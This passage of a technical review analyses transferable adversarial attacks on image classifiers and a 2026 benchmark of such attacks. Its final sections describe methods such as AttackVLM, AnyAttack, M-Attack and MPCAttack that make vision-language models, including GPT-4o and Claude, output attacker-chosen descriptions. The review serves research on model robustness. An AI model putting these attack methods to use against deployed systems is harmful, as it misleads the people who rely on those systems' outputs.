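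Most of M3D's own gain came from making its two surrogates disagree, and simply having two helped much less. This supports overfitting as an alternative to the class-boundary explanation, since a generator trained against one fixed classifier can rely on features that only that classifier responds to. Naseer and colleagues saw an example of this when they trained generators for the snowmobile class on two DenseNets. One generator drew mainly the vehicle's blades, and the other drew mainly the pine trees in the background.

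Overfitting to a fixed surrogate can't be the whole explanation either, because cross-entropy with the logits divided by 5 also used one fixed ResNet-50, yet averaged 90.2% on the four unseen models, close to M3D's 93.6%. The two methods may work for a related reason, since both keep the generator improving images that the surrogate already assigns to the target class. Dividing the logits keeps the loss from fading on these images, while M3D changes the surrogates. Training M3D with divided logits would show whether the two gains add up or largely overlap.

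## One generator for many target classes

TTP and M3D train a separate generator for each target class, but a generator that takes the target as an input can serve several. AI-GAN and GAP++ do this on small images. The approach also works on ImageNet with a few targets, and one recent method lost less than three percentage points of targeted transfer success by sharing a generator among eight classes. Targeted success falls much further when one generator has to cover hundreds of classes, or classes missing from the training set.

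### How the generator receives its target

*Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) introduced C-GSP. It represents the target as a one-hot code, a list of 1,000 numbers with a 1 for the target class and 0 for every other. A small network turns the code into a shorter vector, and the generator attaches a copy of this vector to the image's features at every position. Training picks a random target for each image and minimises cross-entropy on a fixed surrogate. C-GSP stays within the budget by multiplying the tanh of its output by ε, whereas CDA uses clipping.

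The low-frequency generator in *LFAA* (2023) keeps C-GSP's architecture and one-hot code, but adds its output to a blurred copy of the image, then clips the result to within the perturbation budget of the original. The blur removes some of the original's texture, and the generator adds the target class's texture. Wang, Shi and Wang chose this design after replacing the fine detail of 1,000 images with that of a bull mastiff photograph. Five classifiers mislabelled 21% to 42% of the resulting images, but labelled only 0.3% to 6.1% as "bull mastiff".

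In *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) replaced the one-hot code with text. Their method, CGNC, puts the class name into the phrase "a photo of a ..." and encodes the phrase with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The generator compresses the resulting 512 numbers to 16 and copies these to every position, as in C-GSP. It also uses all 512 in attention layers near the output.

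A generator can take a photograph of the target class as input instead of a label. *Any Target Can be Offense* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, GAKer, as a form of "generalized latent infection". The surrogate turns the photograph into a feature vector, which then enters every block of the generator. Training uses no label. It rewards similarity between the surrogate's features for the altered image and for the photograph and, at half the weight, between its features for the perturbation alone and for the photograph. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes SIM, another generator with an image input, alongside TTP and M3D.

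The codes in C-GSP, LFAA, CGNC and GAKer are single vectors with no spatial layout. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid instead. Its method, 2D-TGAF, gives the class name to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and takes the model's internal representation of a picture, which has four values at each point of a 64 by 64 grid. The generator can then receive different information for different parts of the image.

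### Shared and separate generators compared

The table gives the average targeted success rate on six unseen models, with the same eight targets and a budget of 16 levels. "Separate" means one generator per target.

| Method | Generators | Inception v3 surrogate | ResNet-152 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | Separate | 45.1% | 40.7% |
| TTP | Separate | 31.1% | 60.1% |
| C-GSP | Shared | 51.1% | 47.0% |
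| CGNC | Shared | 52.8% | 58.4% |
| CGNC, fine-tuned for each target | Separate | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| 2D-TGAF | Shared | 68.9% | 64.3% |

C-GSP beats eight CDA generators by about six points with either surrogate, but this doesn't show that sharing one generator among target classes helps. When Yang and colleagues replaced clipping with tanh in single-target CDA generators, success rose by 4.4 to 12.9 points on five unseen models. That change alone could account for C-GSP's lead.

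The gain from CGNC's text descriptions is also uncertain. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, Fang and colleagues report that CGNC leads C-GSP by ten points, but their figures for C-GSP on two of the six victim models are 20 and 30 points below those in C-GSP's own paper. With the original figures, which the table uses, the lead is under two points.

Comparing two versions of the same method gives a better measure of how much sharing one model among targets lowers success. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of CGNC for each target, its success rate rose by 17 points with Inception v3 and 10 with ResNet-152. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Flow*, found a much smaller difference. Their method uses a pretrained diffusion model to move the image partway towards noise, then a fine-tuned copy of that model to turn the result into an image that the surrogate assigns to the target.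 With Inception v3 as the surrogate, Dual-Flow averaged 74.0% with one model for the eight targets and 76.8% in its single-target version.

2D-TGAF has no single-target version for comparison. It beats TTP with both surrogates but scores below the fine-tuned CGNC generators, by 1.1 points with Inception v3 and 4.6 points with ResNet-152.

Sun and colleagues compared one GAKer generator, trained on 200 classes, with ten TTP generators on the same ten target classes. Averaged over seven unseen models, GAKer did better with a ResNet-50 surrogate (60.7% versus 52.9%) but worse with DenseNet-121 (54.6% versus 60.1%) and VGG-19 (15.8% versus 28.2%).

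Wang and colleagues first tested LFAA on four target classes, apparently with a separate generator for each. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, LFAA's targeted success rate averaged 44.0% on five unseen models, compared with 23.3% for CDA. They then covered 100 target classes with two generators, each handling 50, and LFAA's average fell to 21.8%. C-GSP fell from 29.0% to 9.2% in the same two tests. Because the target classes changed along with the number per generator, sharing a generator among classes may explain only part of these falls.

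### Too many targets for one generator

Yang and colleagues trained 20 C-GSP generators, each with 50 targets, to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Average success was 29.1% with Inception v3 as the surrogate, down from 51.1% with eight targets. They found that success declined as they raised the number of targets per generator from 10 to 200, and attributed this to the limited capacity of a single network. They did not vary the generator's size in that experiment, so it does not show that a larger network would prevent the decline.

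Less training per target could produce the same decline. In one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, a generator with eight targets trains on about 160,000 images per target, and one with 200 targets trains on 6,400. The amount of training matters, since CGNC's average with ResNet-152 fell from 58.4% to 37.9% when Fang and colleagues trained it on a quarter of ImageNet with the same eight targets.

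Some of the fall in success from eight targets to 1,000 may also be because the added targets are harder. Even CDA, which uses a separate generator for each target, did worse on 100 targets than on 10.

Success also depends on which classes share a generator. Yang and colleagues compared ten similar targets with ten diverse ones, and found that the similar set trained less well and transferred less. They therefore chose the 50 classes for each generator to be as different as possible, judging similarity by the surrogate's final-layer weights. Both sets had ten targets, so a limit on the number of classes per generator can't explain the difference. Similar inputs may make it hard for the generator to distinguish its targets. But a victim model is also more likely to confuse two similar classes, which would reduce the success of separate generators too.

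Chen and colleagues also blame limited capacity, and Dual-Flow's small drop in success from sharing one generator across targets is consistent with that. But their method differs from CGNC in its pretraining and training procedure as well as its network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity. Training the same generator at several sizes, with equal training per target, would test this explanation directly.

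### What the label code contributes

Fang and colleagues argue that a generator given a one-hot code can learn about the target only from the surrogate. Liu and colleagues extend this criticism to CGNC's text vectors, which they say lose the target's spatial detail.

A single-target generator such as TTP can transfer well even though it receives no code. During training, it learns what its target class looks like and stores this in its weights. A shared generator could do the same for every class it trains on and use the code only to select one. A poor code is therefore not enough to explain poor transfer to those classes.

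Fang and colleagues tested their explanation by putting one-hot codes back into CGNC. The averages below cover four unseen models, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

| Version of CGNC | Text code | One-hot code |
|---|---|---|
| With attention layers | 65.4% | 54.7% |
| Without attention layers | 59.2% | 57.4% |

Using text instead of one-hot labels raised success by almost 11 points with the attention layers but by less than two without them. When Fang and colleagues kept the attention layers but removed the small network that compresses the text vector, success fell to 53.2%, below both one-hot versions. Most of the benefit of text therefore depends on how the generator processes it.

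The attention layers probably do not supply spatial detail either. Fang and colleagues describe using a single text vector for each image. Attention over a single item always gives it full weight, so the layers would add the same information everywhere in the image.

Liu and colleagues replaced the grid in 2D-TGAF with CGNC's text vector and kept the rest of the method. Average success fell from 68.9% to 62.7% with Inception v3 and from 64.3% to 60.0% with ResNet-152. This is the most direct evidence that a two-dimensional code helps, but the grid also has 16,384 values to the text vector's 512 and comes from a different pretrained model. Shuffling the grid's positions would show how much of the gain depends on spatial layout.

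### Overfitting to the surrogate

Liu and colleagues also suggest that shared generators learn only the target features that the surrogate relies on. Their first evidence is a few sample perturbations. Those that C-GSP and CGNC produced for the target "barometer" had no pointer or scale markings, which other models may need to recognise the class.

During training, 2D-TGAF sets two random blocks of each perturbation to zero, so the remaining parts have to produce the target label alone. With ResNet-152, removing the masks lowered average success from 64.3% to 60.0%, about as much as replacing the grid did. With Inception v3, average success was 9.2 points lower with CGNC's masks, which have a fixed size and position, than with the random ones.

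Masking also accounts for more than half of the gain from CGNC's single-target versions. With Inception v3, ordinary fine-tuning for each target raised the average from 52.8% to 60.5%, and adding masks raised it to 70.0%. With ResNet-152, the average went from 58.4% to 62.4% and then to 68.8%. A shared generator can also be trained with masks, as in 2D-TGAF, so comparing CGNC's shared generator with the masked single-target versions overstates how much sharing lowers success.

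These results fit the overfitting explanation but do not prove it. Less overfitting should raise success on unseen models without necessarily raising it on the surrogate, yet in 2D-TGAF the masks also raised success on the surrogate, ResNet-152, from 95.3% to 97.8%. The masks may simply make the generator put more of the target class's features in the image.

### Classes missing from training

A generator learns no meaning for the one-hot code of a class it never trained on. Sun and colleagues trained C-GSP and GAKer on 200 ImageNet classes and then used the other 800 as targets. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, C-GSP's success was about 0.1%, the rate expected by chance. GAKer averaged 12.8% on seven unseen models, compared with 53.3% for the 200 trained classes. Its rate on VGG-19 was 26.02%. The paper's text gives 41.69% for that model, but the results table lists that figure as the rate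 on the surrogate.

These 800 classes were new to the generator, but the surrogate had trained on all 1,000. Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, argue that this gives GAKer an advantage, because GAKer still uses the surrogate to encode the target photograph after training. Their method, CD-MTA, encodes the photograph with part of the generator and preserves the photograph's spatial layout. Its loss compares the altered image with the photograph position by position, using features from a middle layer of the surrogate.

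On the 800 classes, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CD-MTA averaged 27.9% on eight unseen models. GAKer averaged 13.8% and CGNC 1.1%, even though CGNC could get a description of every class from CLIP. The content of the code matters much more for classes outside the training set, because the generator has no stored pattern to select for them.

Gonçalves and colleagues also tried computing the loss from the surrogate's last feature layers and from its logits. Both worked less well than the middle layers, which supports their view that class-specific features generalise poorly to new targets.

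A test of whether generators fall back on their trained classes used 40,000 images per method, aimed at the 800 new classes, and examined the resulting wrong labels. About 30% of these labels belonged to the 200 trained classes for CGNC and GAKer, compared with about 20% for random noise and a similar share for CD-MTA. The ten-point excess is evidence of overfitting to the trained classes, but it can explain only a minority of the failures. If the count includes images that reached their intended new class, CD-MTA's share is also lower partly because it succeeds more often.

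Classifiers trained on other datasets are a harder test, because neither the generator nor the surrogate has trained on their labels. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CD-MTA made three classifiers of 200 bird species predict the chosen species 8% to 11% of the time, where chance is about 0.5%. GAKer's rate was at most 1.2%. On the ten-class datasets CIFAR-10 and STL-10, CD-MTA's rates were 11.8% and 6.7%, no better than the roughly 11% expected from random wrong labels.

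## The 2026 benchmark of transfer attacks

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published results for more than a hundred transfer attacks, all run with the same images and perturbation budget. The best untargeted attack had an average success rate of 91.2%, and the best targeted attack 56.6%. Some of the figures need correcting before use because the averages include the surrogate model, errors on clean images count as successes, and a few targeted results look wrong.

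### Images, victims and defences

The benchmark uses 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, each with a true label and an assigned target. Every attack may change each pixel value by up to 16 levels. Iterative attacks move in steps of 1.6 levels, with 10 iterations for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. The surrogate is a ResNet-50 unless Wang and colleagues specify another model.

The undefended victims are three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3) and four transformers, which process an image as a set of patches (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). There are also five defences. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, describe how each type works:

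- **AT** is a robustly trained model. The benchmark takes its version from Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, who trained a ResNet-50 on one-step FGSM examples with random starting points.
- **HGD** removes noise from the image with a network trained to protect the classifier's features or logits.
- **RS**, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to copies of the image and combines the predictions.
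- **NRP** cleans the image with a network trained to bring its features back to those of the unaltered image.
- **DiffPure** adds noise to the image, then removes it with a diffusion model.

The benchmark's reported average covers all 13 models, including the ResNet-50 itself. The table therefore also gives the average for the seven undefended victim models alone. All figures are success rates in per cent.

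| Attack | ResNet-50 | Seven undefended victims | AT | All 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 49.2 | 28.5 | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| I-FGSM, untargeted | 99.6 | 19.6 | 39.7 | 27.7 |
| I-FGSM with momentum, untargeted | 99.9 | 34.3 | 40.6 | 38.3 |
| LTP generator, untargeted | 99.6 | 87.5 | 41.1 | 75.1 |
| L2T, untargeted | 99.5 | 85.5 | 48.6 | 76.4 |
| OPS, untargeted | 99.8 | 96.5 | 60.9 | 91.2 |
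| Logit attack, targeted | 57.2 | 14.6 | 0.1 | 14.8 |
| Everywhere, targeted | 99.8 | 54.0 | 0.2 | 41.3 |
| M3D generator, targeted | 88.5 | 61.9 | 0.2 | 46.8 |
| L2T, targeted | 100.0 | 77.6 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OPS, targeted | 84.4 | 23.7 | 45.2 | 37.7 |

Including surrogates in the average matters most for attacks built on several models at once. An untargeted plain ensemble attack built on the four convolutional networks fooled the four transformers 54.4% of the time. The targeted version, apparently built on the same surrogates, made the transformers predict the chosen label only 0.6% of the time. Its reported average is still 26.2% because it almost always succeeded on three of the convolutional networks.

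### The same attacks with both goals

Wang and colleagues also ran several untargeted attacks with a target label, which allows a more direct comparison of targeted and untargeted success. The averages below are for the seven undefended victim models.

| Attack | What it changes | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | Learns which image transformations to combine | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks of the image | 84.5% | 27.0% |
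| DeCoWA | Warps the image | 81.8% | 25.9% |
| BFA | Suppresses features specific to the surrogate | 80.7% | 3.7% |
| STM | Mixes in a copy of the image in another style | 79.3% | 15.1% |

The untargeted success rates of these five attacks differ by at most about six percentage points, while their targeted rates range from 3.7% to 77.6%. An attack's untargeted success is therefore a very poor predictor of how well it can make an unseen model output a given label.

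BFA's low targeted rate is only partly due to poor transfer, since even against the surrogate it reached the target on just 24.8% of images. Suppressing the original image's features is enough to cause a mistake, but it does not add features of the target class.

The LTP generator takes this approach further and uses no class label at all. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, give its training goal as making the surrogate's middle-layer features for the altered image as different as possible from those for the original:

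maximise ‖f_l(x) − f_l(x')‖²

Here f_l(x) is the output of layer l for image x. Nakka and Alahi found that LTP adds nearly the same pattern to every image. In the layer they examined, it left about 83% of the 512 neurons largely unaffected and mainly disrupted a few that respond to circular textures. Such a pattern can cause many different mistakes, but the loss does not direct it towards a particular label.

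LTP's results on transformers vary widely between experiments. Nakka and Alahi tested four earlier generators, including LTP, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10 levels. LTP fooled 16 convolutional networks 71.5% of the time on average, but none of the four generators averaged more than 18.9% on seven transformers. In the benchmark, LTP averages 78.9% on four transformers. The benchmark's larger budget probably helped, and it also used different victim models.

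### How L2T chooses its transformations

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, designed L2T for untargeted attacks. Earlier methods such as diverse inputs apply the same kind of transformation at every iteration, whereas L2T learns which ones to use as the attack proceeds. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Sample several transformations, each a chain of operations such as cropping, rotating or scaling, according to a list of probabilities.
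2. Apply each one to the current adversarial image, and average the gradients.
3. Add the average to the momentum, and update the image by the sign of the total.
4. Change the probabilities to favour operations that raise the loss.

The attack learns the probabilities separately for each image and needs no additional network. Trying every sequence would be impractical, since even five operations, with one applied in each of ten iterations, give 5^10, or nearly ten million, sequences.

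Zhu and colleagues motivated the method with a small test that used ResNet-18 as the surrogate and nine other models as victims. For one image, shuffling worked best in a single iteration. With two iterations, cropping followed by scaling fooled six of the nine models, and starting with shuffling was no longer best on average. Using more kinds of transformation did not always help. Of the three-step sequences shown, the best used shuffling twice and the worst used three different operations.

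L2T's targeted result is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that random resizing helps targeted transfer much more than momentum does. But BSR, DeCoWA and STM also transform the image, and their targeted rates are at least 50 points lower. L2T may do better because it learns which operations to choose, because of the particular operations it uses, or because of the number of copies per iteration. The benchmark has no targeted ablation to separate these explanations.

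On Visformer, L2T succeeds more often with a target (93.6%) than without one (88.0%). The targeted attack ran for 30 times as many iterations, so these results do not show that targeted attacks are easier.

### Why one step can transfer better than ten

FGSM has a higher untargeted success rate than I-FGSM on all 12 models other than the surrogate. The printed averages, 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for I-FGSM, understate this difference because they include the surrogate, on which I-FGSM succeeds twice as often as FGSM. Without the surrogate, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%.

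Wang and colleagues attribute I-FGSM's poor transfer to overfitting. Each new gradient adjusts the image to local details of the surrogate's decision boundary, which other models may not share. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, so it can't adapt to such details.

I-FGSM can also produce a much smaller perturbation than FGSM under the same limit. FGSM moves almost every pixel value by the full 16 levels. I-FGSM moves a value that far only if all ten steps of 1.6 levels go in the same direction. With seven steps up and three down, the net change is 6.4 levels. If the directions were random, the typical change would be about 5 levels.

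Momentum makes successive steps more likely to point in the same direction, so more values should end up close to the limit. It raises I-FGSM's average on the seven undefended victims from 19.6% to 34.3%, above FGSM's 28.5%. VA-I-FGSM, a version with larger steps and additional gradients, reaches 25.9%. Both variants still fool the surrogate more than 99% of the time, so an attack can transfer better without becoming weaker on the surrogate.

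Perturbation size probably matters, since single-step and fully optimised attacks transferred almost equally well in Liu and colleagues' 2016 experiment, where both attacks' perturbations were about the same size. Rescaling I-FGSM's perturbations to the size of FGSM's would show how much of the benchmark's gap is due to overfitting.

### The 40% success rate on the robustly trained model

Most untargeted attacks score between 39% and 50% on AT, and many score almost exactly 40%. Wong and colleagues report two versions of their ImageNet model. The one trained with changes of up to 2 levels misclassifies 39.1% of unaltered images, and the one trained with up to 4 levels misclassifies 44.6%. The many scores near 40% are closer to the first figure, so the benchmark probably uses the 2-level version.

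The benchmark's success formula counts every image that the victim model mislabels, including those it mislabelled before the attack. The model mislabels 39.1% of images before any attack. Assuming that these stay mislabelled, the share of correctly classified images that an attack makes the model mislabel can be estimated as follows.

| Untargeted attack | Reported success on AT | Estimated success on correctly classified images |
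|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 1% |
| FGSM | 40.0% | 1% |
| LTP | 41.1% | 3% |
| L2T | 48.6% | 16% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 36% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 52% |

These estimates are approximate because Wong and colleagues measured clean error on a different set of images, and the benchmark does not report clean error for its own images. The lowest untargeted score on AT, 38.4% for the ADA generator, is slightly below the assumed clean error. Even so, most of the weaker attacks' measured success clearly consists of mistakes the model would make without any attack.

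This problem does not affect targeted attacks, all but one of which score between 0.0% and 0.3% on AT. Chance alone would give about 0.1%. An untargeted rate of 40% and a targeted rate near zero would therefore indicate much the same failure for an attack such as I-FGSM.

The failure comes largely from the transfer, since the AT model is vulnerable to direct attack. Wong and colleagues used PGD with full access to the model and a budget of 2 levels to reduce its accuracy from 60.90% to 43.43%, fooling it on about 29% of the images it had classified correctly. I-FGSM examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fool it on about 1%, with eight times the budget.

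A better surrogate can improve transfer. DRA, the attack with the highest untargeted score on AT, first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images. Wang and colleagues did not test DRA with a target. In earlier experiments, Li and colleagues reached targeted success rates of up to 18.1% against robustly trained victims by including other robustly trained models among the surrogates. The zeros in the benchmark therefore do not rule out targeted transfer to robust models with other attacks or surrogates.

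### The other defences

Targeted L2T succeeds on 86.8% of images against HGD, Everywhere on 56.3%, and M3D, a generator, on 80.2%. HGD therefore hardly protects against these attacks, at least when the attacker isn't restricted to a very weak perturbation. It is an exception to Wang and colleagues' claim that all the targeted input-transformation attacks have limited effectiveness against defences.

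Against NRP, L2T succeeds on 80.2% of images when untargeted and 2.7% when targeted. Against DiffPure, the rates are 42.1% and 2.9%. Clean error can't account for most of the untargeted success, since the lowest untargeted success rates for any attack are 15.3% with NRP and 8.4% with DiffPure. Purifying the image probably removes enough of the target's features to stop the model from predicting the chosen label, but doesn't restore the correct one.

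The results for randomised smoothing are more like those for AT. The weakest untargeted attacks all score about 26% to 28%, and targeted attacks other than OPS score at most 0.4%. As with AT, much of the untargeted figure probably comes from errors the defence would make without an attack, although the benchmark does not report its accuracy on unaltered images.

### Targeted results that do not fit

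The benchmark gives only one formula for success, the untargeted one, in which an attack succeeds when the victim model's prediction differs from the true label. The targeted tables must instead report how often the victim predicts the attacker's chosen label, because under the untargeted formula their scores on AT would be around 40% rather than near zero.

Targeted OPS scores 45.2% on AT, 36.3% with randomised smoothing, 48.8% with NRP and 39.1% with DiffPure, where almost every other targeted attack scores close to zero. Yet it averages only 23.7% on the seven undefended victims, and there is no obvious reason for an attack to reach its target more often on defended models. The most likely explanation is that the four defended scores count any wrong label as a success, since they resemble other attacks' untargeted scores. If so, the printed average of 37.7% is far too high.

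The text also contradicts the table on which attack is best. Wang and colleagues say that Everywhere, which optimises for the target in many parts of the image, achieves state-of-the-art results on nearly all models and defences, but in the table L2T scores higher than Everywhere on 11 of the 13 models and ties with it on the other two. Wang and colleagues also say that transformation attacks designed for targets generally outperform untargeted ones, but the four designed for targets average 20.7%, while the untargeted L2T, BSR, DeCoWA and STM average 30.4%.

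The benchmark also concludes that attacks on a model's intermediate features consistently transfer better than attacks on its logits. Clean Feature Mixup supports this with an average of 37.7%, but feature-space fine-tuning averages 13.3%, below the logit attack's 14.8%. The Poincaré and triplet attack averages 11.6%, but it is a poor example of a feature attack because its losses use logits.

The logit attack's result is doubtful. It reaches the target for only 57.2% of images on the ResNet-50 used to craft them, despite full access to that network and 300 iterations. The Poincaré and triplet attack reaches 100% on the same network, so the targets are achievable. Logit Margin, the related method by Weng and colleagues, scores 56.5%, which suggests that the two logit methods share a problem in their settings or code.

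Different ResNet-50 weights could be part of the cause. Wang and colleagues recommend newer weights from the torchvision library, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. Zhao and colleagues, who published before this recommendation, measured 62.7% for the logit attack on VGG-16 and 9.4% on Inception v3, compared with 22.8% and 19.4% in the benchmark. A weaker attack alone should have lowered both rates, whereas a different surrogate could lower one and raise the other. Another possible cause is that the logit loss ignores competing classes, so on some networks their logits may rise along with the target's. Whatever the cause, the benchmark's 14.8% is weak evidence that the logit loss transfers poorly.

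### What the generators had to produce

The benchmark assigns a target to each photograph, but TTP and M3D need a separate generator for every target class. If the 1,000 targets were drawn at random from all the classes, they would include about 630 different classes. Wang and colleagues do not state how many generators they used or which classes these covered, so the generators may have been scored on far fewer targets than the iterative attacks.

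The difference in targets could affect the ranking, since both CDA and TTP did worse on 100 targets than on 10 in Naseer and colleagues' experiments. M3D's eight-point lead over Everywhere on undefended victims might shrink or disappear if both methods faced the same targets. Its lead over TTP, which averages 36.6% on those victims, is more secure because both are single-target generators and M3D also beat TTP in M3D's original tests.

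The surrogate for the generator attacks is also uncertain. The benchmark generally uses ResNet-50, but the captions of the generator tables do not name it, whereas those of most other tables do. Generators usually do best on the network they were trained against, yet TTP succeeds on 71.1% of images on ResNet-50 and 71.8% on VGG-16. If Wang and colleagues used existing generators trained against the older ResNet-50 weights, even the ResNet-50 column would partly measure transfer.

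### Comparisons within and across categories

Wang and colleagues warn that comparing attacks from different categories can be misleading, because an attacker can combine them. The logit attack (14.8% on average) changes the loss, whereas Everywhere (41.3%) and L2T (56.6%) change the image before the surrogate processes it. These averages therefore do not show that an attacker should replace one attack with another. Using the logit loss within L2T might work better than either alone, but the benchmark does not test such combinations.

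Newer attacks are not always better than older ones in the same category. Among the untargeted gradient-based methods, VMI-FGSM from 2021 averages 52.7%, while AI-FGTM from 2022 averages 36.3% and AdaMSI-FGM from 2024 averages 39.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons in earlier papers, which often left out strong existing attacks.

A paper by Shaar and colleagues, published shortly after the benchmark, has the same problem. It introduces LTA, an untargeted attack that alters an image through the internal representation of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. When the attack images are crafted on ResNet-50, LTA averages 87.6% success on the seven undefended victims, and Shaar and colleagues describe its transferability as state-of-the-art. Their comparison leaves out OPS, which averages 96.5% on the same seven architectures in the benchmark. LTA may also have had slightly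 more freedom, because it penalises changes above 16 levels but doesn't forbid them.

Shaar and colleagues provide a useful check on the benchmark's untargeted figures. They reran several of the same attacks from ResNet-50 on another 1,000 images. For BFA, P2FA, ANDA, GI-FGSM and DiffAttack, every result on the undefended models is within five percentage points of the benchmark's. They did not run targeted attacks, so the benchmark's doubtful targeted results have no comparable check.

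## Vision-language models, where the target is a description

A vision-language model takes an image, usually with a question, and answers in words. It has no fixed list of labels, so an attacker who wants a particular answer targets a description instead of a class. In an example from *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), an altered photograph of a butterfly led several models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, to describe a person in bed with cats.

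### Replacing the target label

Most vision-language models use an image encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers (its features) for a language model to interpret. Attackers usually create their adversarial examples using public encoders such as CLIP, whose features allow images to be compared with captions.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared two ways of setting the target. Their attack, AttackVLM, can move the altered image's features towards those of a chosen caption. It can also turn the caption into a picture with a text-to-image model and then match that picture:

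maximise similarity(f(x'), f(x_target)), with x' within ε of x

Here f is the image encoder, and the similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features.

Matching the caption directly worked better on the surrogate but worse on other models. On one version of CLIP, the altered image's similarity to the caption was 0.57 with direct matching and 0.30 with picture matching. The generated picture scored only 0.31, so an image at 0.57 probably exploits quirks of the encoder. On BLIP-2, an unseen model, the answers' similarity to the target caption was 0.48 with direct matching and 0.54 with picture matching. Unaltered images scored 0.45. Zhao, Pang and colleagues also attribute the reversal to overfitting.

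With a budget of 8 levels, AttackVLM raised the score on LLaVA, a larger open model, only from 0.39 to 0.40. However, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates close to 100% for targeted captions on LLaVA, presumably with access to its gradients. AttackVLM therefore failed on LLaVA because the attack did not transfer.

### AnyAttack and M-Attack

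Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, trained a generator that accepts any image as its target. CLIP turns the target image into features, and the generator turns these into a perturbation of at most 16 levels, which the attacker adds to an unrelated image. Training moves the altered image's CLIP features closer to the target's and away from those of other images. The generator does not take the unrelated image as input, so it always produces the same perturbation for a given target.

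AnyAttack's first training stage used LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, and one CLIP encoder. The second used a smaller dataset and two more encoders. Much of AnyAttack's lead over earlier attacks comes from the extra encoders. In a test of whether models matched the altered image with the target's description, AnyAttack scored 44.8% with the extra encoders and 17.5% without. SASD-WS, a per-image attack adapted from image classifiers, scored 24.8%.

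*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) returned to optimising each image separately. Its method, M-Attack, also has a budget of 16 levels and runs for 300 steps. At each step, it takes a random crop covering at least half of the altered image, enlarges it to full size and moves its features towards those of the target image. It averages the similarity over three versions of CLIP and updates the image using the sign of the gradient.

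### How researchers score a description

Zhang, Ye and colleagues asked the victim model whether the target text was highly, partially or not relevant to the altered image, and counted either of the first two answers as a success. AnyAttack scored 31% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% on GPT-4o mini, while AttackVLM scored at most 2%.

The M-Attack paper used two other measures. For the first, people gave each target image several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and GPT-4o checked how many matched the victim's description. For the second, the victim described both the altered image and the target image, and a judging model rated how similar the descriptions were from 0 to 1. An attack counted as successful if the rating reached 0.3.

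The success rate depends heavily on the threshold. The judge's instructions define ratings of 0.3 to 0.5 as the same general theme and 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject. The table gives success rates on 1,000 images at different thresholds.

| Threshold | M-Attack, GPT-4o | AnyAttack, GPT-4o | M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | AnyAttack, Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 41.9% | 19.4% | 21.1% |
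| 0.5 | 61.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

About a quarter of M-Attack's images count as successes on GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. The paper's headline claim of "over 90%" is based on the lower threshold and a smaller set of 100 images, where M-Attack scored 95% against GPT-4o. The descriptions matched every keyword for only 13% of those images.

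### Spoiling a description and choosing one

An untargeted attack only has to make the description wrong. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, count an untargeted success when the similarity between the descriptions of the altered and original images is below 0.5. A description of any other subject therefore counts, and a vague one may count too. For a targeted success, the similarity between the descriptions of the altered and target images has to exceed 0.5.

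The paper's own attack, MPCAttack, combines features from CLIP, InternVL3-1B (a small vision-language model) and DINOv2 (an encoder trained on images without labels). The table gives average success on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 with a budget of 16 levels.

| Attack | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 0.1% | 13.5% |
| AnyAttack | 0.6% | 18.9% |
| M-Attack | 44.5% | 78.7% |
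| MPCAttack | 63.4% | 90.6% |

*Chain of Attack* (2024), which introduced the first attack in the table, had also found it much easier to make large models give unrelated descriptions than ones the attacker chose.

Some of the untargeted successes were probably not caused by the attacks. Chain of Attack's untargeted rate was 5% to 7% on three of the models but 36.1% on Claude 3.5. A model can describe the same picture differently each time, and the judge may then rate the two descriptions below 0.5. As with clean error in classifiers, this raises the untargeted rate far more than the targeted one. Li, Xu and colleagues do not report a rate for unaltered images, which would allow a correction.

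The results also depend on the reference descriptions. On Flickr30K, a set of photographs with captions written by people, the researchers compared the answers with those captions instead of the victim's own descriptions. MPCAttack's average success rate fell to 19.1% for targeted attacks and 54.9% for untargeted ones. The drop may partly reflect differences between how people and models describe pictures.

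### Per-image attacks take the lead

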